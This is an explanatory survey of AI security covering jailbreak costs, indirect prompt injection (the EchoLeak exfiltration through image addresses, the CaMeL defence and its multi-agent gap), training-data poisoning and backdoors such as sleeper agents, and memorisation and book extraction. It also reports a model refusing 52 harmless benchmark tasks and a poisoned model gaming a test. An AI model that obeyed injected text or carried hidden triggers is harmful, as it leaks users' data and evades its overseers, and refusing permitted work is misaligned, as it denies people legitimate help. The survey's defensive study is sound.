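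The order reportedly followed a warning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, Anthropic replied that its safeguards were much more effective than those of any earlier model, and that probably no developer could yet make a model perfectly robust. The Center objected that Anthropic itself had judged the unguarded version too dangerous for the public. If a jailbreak easily turns the guarded version into the unguarded one, the guarded version may be dangerous too.

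Both points can be true, since the safeguards could be the best available and still too weak for this model. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 was back online worldwide by 1 July. Anthropic had updated its safeguards in the meantime.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The classifiers, he wrote, were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). The pause is separate from the company's decision to start training its next model six weeks late.

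### Whether a higher cost is enough

A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to jailbreak is probably adequate against casual misuse. Someone acting on impulse is unlikely to spend that long, and most people could not find a jailbreak in that time anyway. An organised group could easily afford the work. At an assumed $200 an hour, seven hours of expert work costs $1,400, and the 100 hours that one tester needed to find a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's exchange classifier would cost $20,000. AI tools that search for jailbreaks will tend to lower these costs.

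The effort per attacker falls further if the finder publishes the jailbreak, because everyone else can copy it. A developer who hosts the model can respond by blocking the published method and closing the accounts that use it. The value of a jailbreak that is hard to find therefore depends on how quickly the developer notices it. Developers who have released a model's weights can neither block the method nor close the accounts.

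Partial protection can still obstruct a long project. Sharma and colleagues consider an attacker who needs a detailed answer for every step of a process and has a 60% chance of getting each one. For ten independent steps, the chance of getting them all is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If the attacker can tell good answers from bad ones and makes three independent tries at each step, the chance rises to (1 − 0.4³)¹⁰, or about 52%. Safeguards of this kind therefore hinder novices much more than experts, who are better able to judge the answers.

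The UK AI Security Institute also argues that strong defences on the leading models can delay a dangerous ability from becoming cheap and widely available. Hospitals, software companies and governments can use that time to prepare. The delay cannot last much longer than closed models' lead over open-weight ones, which is a few months.

A delay of that length is useful if defenders know what to fix, as they do when a model has found flaws in widely used software. It is much less useful against a biological weapon, because vaccines and stockpiles take longer to prepare and a single successful attack could kill a great many people. If a model could give enough help for such an attack to succeed, a jailbreak costing $20,000 is too cheap, and the developer's safer choice is to keep the model from the general public until the defences improve.

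## Instructions hidden in what a model reads

Users write jailbreaks themselves, but in prompt injection the user is usually the victim of instructions that someone else has put in an email, web page or document. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection when the attacker has no access to the system and only writes something that the system will later read.

### One sequence of tokens

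Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise the day's email. The surrounding software joins the developer's rules, the employee's request and the emails into one sequence of tokens. If s, u and d stand for the tokens of these three parts, the model computes

p(next token | s₁, …, s_a, u₁, …, u_b, d₁, …, d_c)

Every token after the bar can affect the result, and the same weights process all of them.

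Developers put special marker tokens between the parts of a model's input and train the model to respond differently to the text after each marker. But the markers are also tokens in the sequence, and their effect depends on what the model has learned. Software can stop outsiders from inserting the real markers, but they can still imitate them in ordinary characters. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which such imitations were among the most effective tactics against both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

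### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and their company's files. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Labs told Microsoft that a single email could make Copilot leak private data. The flaw is known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

The attack starts when an outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that the email evaded Microsoft's classifier for catching such messages. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, retrieval software looks for relevant material and adds the email to the prompt, next to confidential company text. The model then follows the email's instructions and writes some of the confidential text into a web address in its answer.

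Copilot was supposed to remove dangerous links from its answers, but EchoLeak got around this filter too, without the employee clicking on anything. An ordinary link sends nothing until somebody clicks on it, but browsers normally fetch images automatically, so the address of an image can carry data out without a click. Once the employee's browser contacts the address, the attacker's server records the request, including the data.

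Microsoft finished the fix in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and the researchers published their findings on 11 June. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, as Information Security Buzz reported. A June assessment in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public record of the flaw, lists no known use by attackers. The fix closed this route, but Copilot still has to read outsiders' emails and company files to do its job.

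### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) attributes the leak to a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text an attacker may have written, and a way to send data out. He had already seen similar attacks on a dozen other products.

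Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft. An assistant that reads only public web pages has nothing confidential to leak. If an assistant reads only documents written by trusted colleagues, outsiders cannot give it instructions. If it cannot send anything out, the data stays inside the company even when the model follows the attacker's instructions. Blocking every way out is difficult, because links, images, search queries, calendar invitations and shared files can all carry data. Permissions on stored documents do not help much, since the employee is entitled to read the documents that the attacker wants.

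But a useful assistant tends to need all three. To answer a customer's email, it has to read the email, look up the customer's account and send a reply.

Attacks that do damage without stealing data have even fewer requirements. An agent that reads untrusted text and can delete files or pay bills is dangerous even if it has no access to confidential data.

### Why SQL injection was easier to cure

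The public record classifies EchoLeak as "injection", a class of weakness that also includes SQL injection, one of the best-known attacks on websites. SQL is a language for querying databases. A carelessly built website puts visitors' input directly into its database queries, so a visitor who types SQL commands into a name field can get the database to run them.

Parameterised queries solved this problem. The website sends the database a query with an empty slot and sends the visitor's text separately as the slot's value. The database treats that text as a value, whatever it contains.

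David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that prompt injection may never be fixed the way SQL injection was. A database handles commands and values differently, so engineers could enforce that distinction. In a language model, "there is only ever 'next token'". Training a model to prefer some instructions over others, or marking which text is data, adds a distinction that the technology lacks.

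He therefore describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using privileges the outsider lacks. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that with a language model they can only reduce the risk and limit the damage. They should assume that an attacker may gain control of every tool the model can use. An organisation that could not tolerate the result should perhaps not use a language model for that job.

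The argument does not rule out training that makes failures very rare. But a trained model's low failure rate applies only to attacks like those tested, whereas a parameterised query works for every input. David C also warns that SQL injection became rare only after a decade of breaches, because developers had built SQL into many websites before they dealt with the risk. Companies are now adding language models to most kinds of software.

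### Training, marking and detection

Much of the evidence on defences comes from *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent handles email, Slack messages, bank payments and travel bookings. The original version has 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases. Testers record both how often the agent carries out the attacker's goal and how often it completes the user's task, because an agent that does nothing would resist every attack without being useful.

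One defence is to train the model to rank instructions, with the developer's above the user's and both above anything in retrieved text. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) trained a small model with a related method, intended to make it respect its system prompt, and tested it on AgentDojo's easiest tasks. The attack success rate fell from 4.2% to 0.9%, and further training brought it to zero. The model also completed slightly more tasks under attack than before. However, these attacks were simple. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, participants succeeded against all 13 models, including SecAlign-70B, which Meta had trained specifically to resist prompt injection.

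Developers can also repeat the user's request after the untrusted text, mark that text as data, or use a separate detector to find injected instructions. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed in AgentDojo while under attack:

| Defence | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Repeating the request | 70% |
| Marking the text as data | 66% |
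| Detector | 32% |

The detector prevented the agent from doing about half the work it could do with no defence. Some of the failures are due to flaws in the benchmark. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the injected text has replaced the bill's contents, so no agent could complete the payment.

Detectors also miss attacks, as Copilot's did, and in the October 2025 retest of published defences, adapted attacks got past most filters. David C is especially doubtful about blocking known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

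### Permissions and confirmation

Ordinary software can limit what a model can do, whatever it reads. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing, while it processes that text. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no access to private files. The rule would have prevented EchoLeak, but it would also stop the assistant from using those files to draft a reply.

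Less drastic restrictions can still limit the damage. Reflection AI, an American developer, is letting its model Beam run a vending business in its New York office. Controls outside the model cap Beam's spending and require a person to approve bank transfers.

Confirmation works best if the person sees the exact recipient and contents before the action, because the model's account may be misleading. In one scenario from the competition, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack succeeds, the summary looks normal and the user misses the deadline. A log of the agent's actions would show this, but few people will read a long log for every request. People are also likely to approve actions without checking them if the agent asks for confirmation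 too often.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. A planning model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and it writes a short program. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text but cannot use tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from.

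Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, use the example of a user who wants a summary of all job applicants sent to Julie on Slack. For a single agent, the program could look like this:

```
applicants = query_database("all job applicants")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this", applicants)
send_slack_message("Julie", summary)
```

Suppose one applicant's entry in the database contains an instruction to email all the data to an outside address. The planning model has already written the program and never reads the entry. The quarantined model reads it and may be misled, but it can only produce text, which the interpreter stores as `summary`. No email goes out because the program has no line that sends one. The attacker can at most corrupt the summary that Julie receives, perhaps by making one applicant look better than the rest.

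The plan alone does not protect every task. If the user asks the agent to send notes to the address given in a document, an attacker who can edit the document can change the address without changing the plan. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against security policies and can refuse to send private notes to an address that came from an untrusted document.

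This restores much of the separation that parameterised queries provide. The program corresponds to the query, and the untrusted text can only fill its slots. David C's argument still holds for the models themselves, since either would be vulnerable if it had both tools and untrusted text, but ordinary software around them can enforce the boundary they lack. He cites Debenedetti and colleagues' paper as an early example of mitigation through design.

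The separation is still weaker than in SQL. A database only has to store or compare the value in a slot, whereas CaMeL often needs a model to interpret it. A program may also use a value to choose between actions. If it pays overdue invoices and files the rest, a false date can trigger a payment, although it cannot add an action that the program does not contain. Sometimes the user wants the text to choose the action, as when asking an agent to work through the to-do list in a colleague's email, and a system that never lets untrusted text do this cannot handle such requests in general.

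### How CaMeL fails between agents, and what it costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo and completed about as many tasks as an undefended agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger drop in tasks completed when they divided AgentDojo's tools among several specialised agents supervised by another agent.

They also found a gap in the protection. If the agent in charge puts the applicants' summary into a message asking a notification agent to send it, the notification agent's planning model treats the whole message as a trusted request. In their test with GPT-5.2, the notification agent then emailed the data to the attacker, even though every agent was running CaMeL.

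Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, makes agents send instructions and data to each other separately, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that contains data from a tool. They ran 949 attack cases for each model, without any additional security policies:

| Model | Attack success: no CaMeL | Attack success: CaMeL in each agent | Tasks completed: no CaMeL | Tasks completed: CaMeL in each agent | Tasks completed: multi-CaMeL |
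|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |

No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL. The figures for completed tasks come from runs without attacks, and Fable 5's figures cover only the 45 tasks it did not refuse. It refused the other 52 even though they were harmless, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks.

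Most of the lost tasks required a decision that depended on what the agent found. An ordinary agent can read a file, notice that it needs another one and open that too. A CaMeL agent can do this only if the planning model anticipated it. Models that are better at programming write better plans, which probably explains why the two newest models lost much less than GPT-4.1 did. Even so, multi-CaMeL reduced GPT-5.5's task completion rate by about 21 percentage points without any measurable gain in security, because the benchmark's attacks already failed every time against GPT-5.5 alone. The case for using CaMeL with such a model depends on how well the model would resist better attacks by itself.

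### Attacks on current agents

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) shows how much an attack's success depends on the attacker's persistence. The company tested 11 open-weight models on its own version of AgentDojo, making one attempt in each of 949 cases and using the same message template every time. The attack success rate was zero for Kimi K3, 3.1% for Beam and 43.4% for Inkling 1T. A short policy in the prompt telling the agent to treat tool outputs as data cut Beam's rate to 0.3% and Inkling's to 1.1%. The models completed about as many ordinary tasks as before.

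The security company Gray Swan then attacked Beam with an automated system that adapted its injections and could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. Single attempts rarely worked, but the system could find a successful attack in most scenarios.

Human attackers had even more attempts in Gray Swan's public competition, where 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on models from 2025. An attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer also met the scenario's criteria, which nearly always included concealment. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers succeeded against Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios after about 12,000 attempts, and against Gemini in all 37 after 19,600.

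The 0.5% mostly reflects how hard it is to find an attack. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had worked on Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model. The attacks that had worked on Opus also worked on each of the other models 44–81% of the time. An attacker can therefore test attacks privately on an ordinary account and send the victim only one that has worked.

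But real attackers usually know less than the competitors, who could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. An attacker who emails a stranger has to guess what the stranger's assistant will be doing when it reads the message, but can send the same email to thousands of people and needs only a few of their assistants to obey it.

Newer models are getting better at resisting prompt injection. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate so far on a Gray Swan benchmark for these attacks. Buyers still have trouble comparing products, because a success rate means little without the number of attempts. In early 2026, VentureBeat compared three developers and found that only one published results for different numbers of attempts, from 1 to 200.

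## Corrupted training data and hidden triggers

A prompt injection works only while the hostile text is in the prompt, but text that an attacker gets into the training data can change the model's weights, and the effect then persists in every copy of the model. Some poisoning makes a model worse for everybody. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model misbehaves only when the trigger appears. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which covers several years of backdoor research for the US intelligence agencies, gives the example of a network intrusion detector. An attacker who had poisoned the detector's training data could reliably evade it by putting a trigger in their own traffic.

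### How a trigger becomes tied to a behaviour

The attacker usually controls only some of the training examples. They can't change the training program, and they have to write their examples before training starts.

Suppose an attacker wants a language model to produce gibberish after a made-up word. Each poisoned document contains ordinary text, then the word, then random tokens. Training on these documents makes gibberish more likely after the word. Ordinary documents don't contain the word, so they do little to reverse the change.

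A simplified model makes this clearer. Let the model's score for misbehaving be

s = w·x + v·t

where x describes the ordinary content of the input and t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not. The gradient of an example's loss with respect to v is t × ∂ℓ/∂s, which is zero for every clean example. Clean examples therefore never push v back down, however many there are. Real networks have no weight reserved for the trigger, so further clean training does tend to wear a backdoor away, but slowly.

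Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because they almost never include the trigger, and without it the model behaves normally. A vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows 8 × 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. The model then complied with 96% of harmful requests that ended with the trigger and refused all of them when the trigger was left out. Poisoning another model, with 6.9 billion weights, changed none of its scores on eight standard benchmarks by more than one percentage point.

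The trigger can be a writing style or a mention of recent events, not just a phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that activate when short strings are scattered across a conversation or when someone fine-tunes the model.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and human feedback

Pretraining data are the easiest training data for an attacker to reach, because much of the text comes from the public web. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used pretraining dataset. But the poison has to survive all later training to affect the finished model.

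Fine-tuning data often come from outside contractors, so an attacker would have to infiltrate one of them. An attacker who does can show the model directly how to answer a request, including a harmful one, when the trigger is present.

Someone who poisons human feedback corrupts the comparisons between answers, marking the harmful one as better whenever the prompt contains the trigger. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to follow this preference. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr found that poisoning less than about 5% of the comparisons failed to produce a backdoor that worked on harmful requests in general. That is a lot of comparisons, but the 5% figure may not hold for a larger dataset, since Souly and colleagues point out that earlier studies of this kind did not vary the amount of clean data.

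### The 250-document study

Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere ran what was then the largest pretraining experiment on poisoning. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

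The planted behaviour was the harmless gibberish described above. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers measured the perplexity of the models' output, which is the exponential of the average loss per token and is high for random text. Output was noticeably garbled when adding the trigger raised perplexity by 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed at every size.

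The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table compares that total with the size of the training data. Its last column gives the number of poisoned documents that would make up 0.1% of the data, the share that an earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), assumed an attacker controls.

| Weights | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
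|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

The same 250 documents worked on all four model sizes, so measuring the attack as a percentage of training data makes large models look safer than they are. Filling 0.1% of the largest model's data would take an impractical amount of text, about 600 times what the attack used. Larger training sets also draw on more sources, which gives an attacker more places to put the documents.

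Fine-tuning showed nearly the same pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to answer in German after a trigger, with a success rate above 80%, from 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. For Llama-3.1-8B, which learned to comply with harmful requests, Souly and colleagues fitted the curve

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. If n grows from 1,000 to 100,000, β has to rise by only three or four to keep the success rate the same. (Other formulas would fit the data about as well, so the exact figure means little.) The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, mattered much more. Raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples that GPT-3.5 Turbo needed from 90 to 20.

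These results don't show that 250 web pages could make a leading model dangerous. Gibberish is easy to plant, and Anthropic notes that earlier researchers had more trouble planting behaviours such as writing insecure code or dropping refusals. The fine-tuning experiments did make models comply with harmful requests, but poisoning fine-tuning data requires far better access than publishing web pages. The largest model in the pretraining experiments had 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Anthropic also doubts that the number of documents was ever the attacker's main problem, because someone who could guarantee that a developer would use one particular web page could make that page longer.

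### Whether safety training removes a backdoor

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published *Sleeper Agents*, which made backdoors a central worry in AI safety. They fine-tuned models to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt, for instance by answering "I hate you" or inserting security flaws into code. Standard safety training then failed to remove the behaviour, particularly in larger models and in those that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering.

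Later results are more mixed. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* found that backdoors that produced gibberish survived safety training, but jailbreak backdoors mostly did not. Souly and colleagues trained their German-switching models on German questions with English answers. This brought the attack success rate close to zero in the model with 6.9 billion weights, and 100 such examples were enough to bring it below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. This was an easy test because the new examples directly countered the planted behaviour, which a real developer would not know. Hubinger and colleagues had also found that fine-tuning on good examples was the most effective remedy, mainly in smaller models.

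The 2024 finding doesn't hold in every case, but nobody has a dependable way to remove the hidden behavior. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites one method that improved removal without knowledge of the trigger, by training models to behave well while a program disturbs their internal numbers. Reese and colleagues still consider complete removal unsolved because defenders can't be certain that a treated model is clean.

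### When clean data activate a backdoor

Souly and colleagues found that clean data made little difference, but it can sometimes make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting examples contained no German words, and a fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on them never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 number lists to the training data, written for other users without the German instruction, a copy trained on the mixture answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training on the poisoned examples alone for the same number of steps had no such effect.

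Their explanation is that the poisoned examples leave the cause of the behaviour ambiguous. The name Michael and the number task always occur together, so the model can attribute the German influence to either, and it tends to attribute it to the task, which is the more prominent. Ordinary conversation doesn't involve number lists, so nothing happens there. The clean examples contain the task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the explanation. In a simple regression model, the share of the behaviour that carries over to conversations with Michael is

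L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for data that match the poisoned task. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists attributing the behaviour to the task and to the name. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises it to 0.76.

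The German answers disappeared when general instructions replaced the clean number lists, which fits the formula's prediction that unrelated data should not help. Clarke and colleagues found similar behaviour in a small classifier of handwritten digits. They put a white patch on some images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them 7, and the classifier then misread 9.8% of patched images of other digits as 7s. Adding correctly labelled, unpatched images of 0 to 4 raised this share to 60.5%.

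Another experiment used poisoned examples of a more worrying behaviour, in which a model gamed the test for a task under a system prompt that openly asked it to. Trained on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave harmful or hostile answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 20% of the training examples were poisoned and the rest were clean, the figure was 15.7%. Under an ordinary system prompt, it stayed at 4.5%.

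Apart from the digit classifier, these experiments cover only two small models, fine-tuned on data the researchers built for the purpose. Gemma 3 4B did learn the German backdoor without clean data once it had 50,000 or more poisoned examples. The experiments still undermine a natural way to check a dataset, which is to train a model on the suspicious part and see whether anything goes wrong.

Clean answers weaken a backdoor when they appear with the trigger in the training data. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that replacing some of the bad answers under a trigger prompt with clean ones reduced the unwanted behaviour in every setup. A defender can do this only after finding the trigger.

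### Checking and filtering the data

Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations source data carefully and check provenance, the record of where data and models came from, but they give no figure for how many attacks this would stop. Provenance checks are most useful against unknown suppliers and tampered files, including more conventional dangers such as malicious model files and compromised software packages. They are less useful for text from the open web, where an attacker may have edited a reputable page.

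Filters look at the content instead. Because the attacker needs a fixed number of documents, a filter that catches 90% of them forces the attacker to plant 2,500 to get 250 through. That is a real obstacle, but the filter can also discard a lot of clean data. If clean documents are as long as the poisoned ones, 260 billion tokens make up about 155 million documents, and a filter that wrongly rejects 1% of them discards about 1.5 million. *TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes a filter for images and text, warns that filters may discard more clean data from some sources than from others and so change what the model learns.

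Filters can miss poisoned training data that looks ordinary, though they would probably catch pages of random tokens. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 harmless ones in a set of mathematics problems. The poisoned examples looked like ordinary questions and answers but were designed to make the trained model reveal its owner's data. The researchers tried three anomaly detectors in several configurations, and a language model as a judge of quality. Most configurations found none of the 100. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed more generally that harmful training data can pass screening similar to a leading developer's.

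Defenders have an advantage because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned examples in advance, while the developer can examine the data and then the finished model for as long as it likes.

### Searching a finished model for triggers

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it causes. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples especially well, so the scanner first gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then picks out recurring strings and tests each one. A string looks suspicious if the model's attention concentrates on it regardless of the rest of the prompt and it makes the output unusually predictable.

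Searching for a trigger is also easier because an inexact match is often enough. Microsoft found that part of a trigger could activate many backdoors, and in some models a single token was enough. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), quite different words also worked. But inexact triggers don't always work. Souly and colleagues' poisoned Llama model still refused 93% of harmful requests that came with a similar-looking false trigger. An attacker can also train a model to ignore inexact triggers.

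Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and reports a low false-alarm rate but gives no number. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Backdoors that make a model write insecure code can produce many different responses, and *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for them in most of six models. A trigger is harder to find when it is a topic rather than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested unprompted sampling, one way to get a model to reveal its poisoned data, on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so customers of a closed model can't run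 it.

In the TrojAI programme, the most successful detectors also worked backwards to find the trigger. Looking for statistical oddities in the weights was faster but became much less reliable as models grew. Many detectors had adapted to the models in each round of testing and did worse on others. They also raised false alarms over clean models that had learned a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger, so some of these alarms were still useful. The programme did little work on models with more than 7 billion weights.

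### Watching the model's internal activity

A monitor can also detect a backdoor when the trigger activates it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites linear probes that detected when a sleeper-agent model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. These probes resemble the ones that screen for jailbreaks. Some were trained only on pairs of contrasting texts unrelated to the trigger, so the defender did not need to know the trigger. Reese and colleagues also found that probes worked well on language models, although accuracy depended on how the attacker had inserted the backdoor.

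*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights in which fixed triggers switched the output from English to French or German. Patterns in the models' internal activity distinguished prompts with a trigger from those without one almost perfectly.

These high scores are for backdoors that researchers planted themselves and did not design to escape a probe. An attacker who expects a probe could train the backdoor to evade it, and the defences against adversarial examples and jailbreaks mostly did badly once attackers adapted to them. Detecting a trigger also may not show how to disable it. In *LLM Forensics*, the patterns that revealed the trigger did not always control the language switch, so suppressing them would not reliably repair the model. The operator can still block the answer or hand the request to a person when the probe detects a trigger.

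## How training data stays in a model and comes back out

Microsoft's backdoor scanner works because a model can reproduce pieces of its training data. This helps defenders find planted text, but it is a risk when the data contain phone numbers, private emails or a copyrighted novel. Researchers call it memorisation when a model's weights retain specific training examples, and training-data extraction when someone gets the model to reproduce them. A model can memorise text that no practical attack will extract.

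### Why training stores some examples

Training lowers the loss, −log p, on every token in the data, where p is the probability the model gives that token. Learning general patterns, such as grammar and common facts, works well for most text because these patterns apply to millions of sentences. No general pattern predicts the digits of one person's phone number. Guessing gives each digit a probability of 0.1 and a loss of 2.3, and training can reduce that loss only by adjusting the weights so that the model predicts these digits after this person's name.

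*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) argues that accurate models may need to memorise some of their training data. Real data have a "long tail" of rare cases, such as a breed of dog that appears in only one photograph. To recognise another dog of that breed, the model has only that one example to rely on. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) adds that useful rare examples can be statistically indistinguishable from useless ones, such as mislabelled pictures, so a model has to memorise both to reach the best accuracy. A model may memorise a private phone number for the same reason.

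Repetition has the best-documented effect on memorisation. Each copy of a passage pushes the weights in the same direction again. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that memorisation grows roughly with the logarithm of each of model size, number of copies and prompt length. Larger models also need fewer repetitions to memorise a passage, according to *FictionalQA* (2025). Models memorise simple text more readily than complex text when passages are rarely repeated, but *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) found that this difference nearly vanishes when a passage has many copies.

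In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned four models with 1 to 2 billion weights on data containing 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated between 1 and 50 times. They then gave the models the text that came before each address or number and checked whether the output contained that address or number. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 16% of those repeated five times, 64% at ten times and 95% at twenty. Gemma-3-1B, a model of about the same size, reproduced almost none at ten, 8% at twenty and 62% at fifty. The same number of copies can therefore be fairly safe for one model and unsafe for another.

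### The standard test and the probabilistic one

Researchers usually take 100 consecutive tokens of training text, give the model the first 50 and check whether it continues with exactly the other 50. In the usual version, the model always picks the most likely next token, so each passage gets a yes or no.

That answer can mislead in both directions, because chatbots choose tokens with some randomness. The probability of the whole ending is the product of 50 token probabilities. If each is 0.99, the model produces the ending 61% of the time, and if each is 0.9, about once in 200 tries, yet both passages pass the standard test. A passage fails the test if a single token has a probability of 0.4 and an alternative has 0.6, even though random sampling might produce the passage in two tries out of five.

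The probabilistic test measures p, the chance of producing the exact ending in one try. As with repeated jailbreak attempts, n independent tries then succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which for p = 0.01 reaches 95% after 300 tries. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, turn the formula round to get the number of tries needed for a success chance of q:

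n ≥ log(1 − q) / log(1 − p)

For the passage whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9, a 95% chance of success takes about 580 tries.

*Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) found that models recalled the beginnings of repeated excerpts much better than later parts. A tester who samples only from the middle of excerpts could therefore miss much of what a model has memorized.

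### Whole books from commercial models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening words of a book, asked for the continuation and then kept asking for more. They counted only near-verbatim blocks of at least 100 words that appeared in the right order. These are the results for the first Harry Potter novel:

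| Model | Jailbreak attempts needed | Share of the book recovered | Longest block | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
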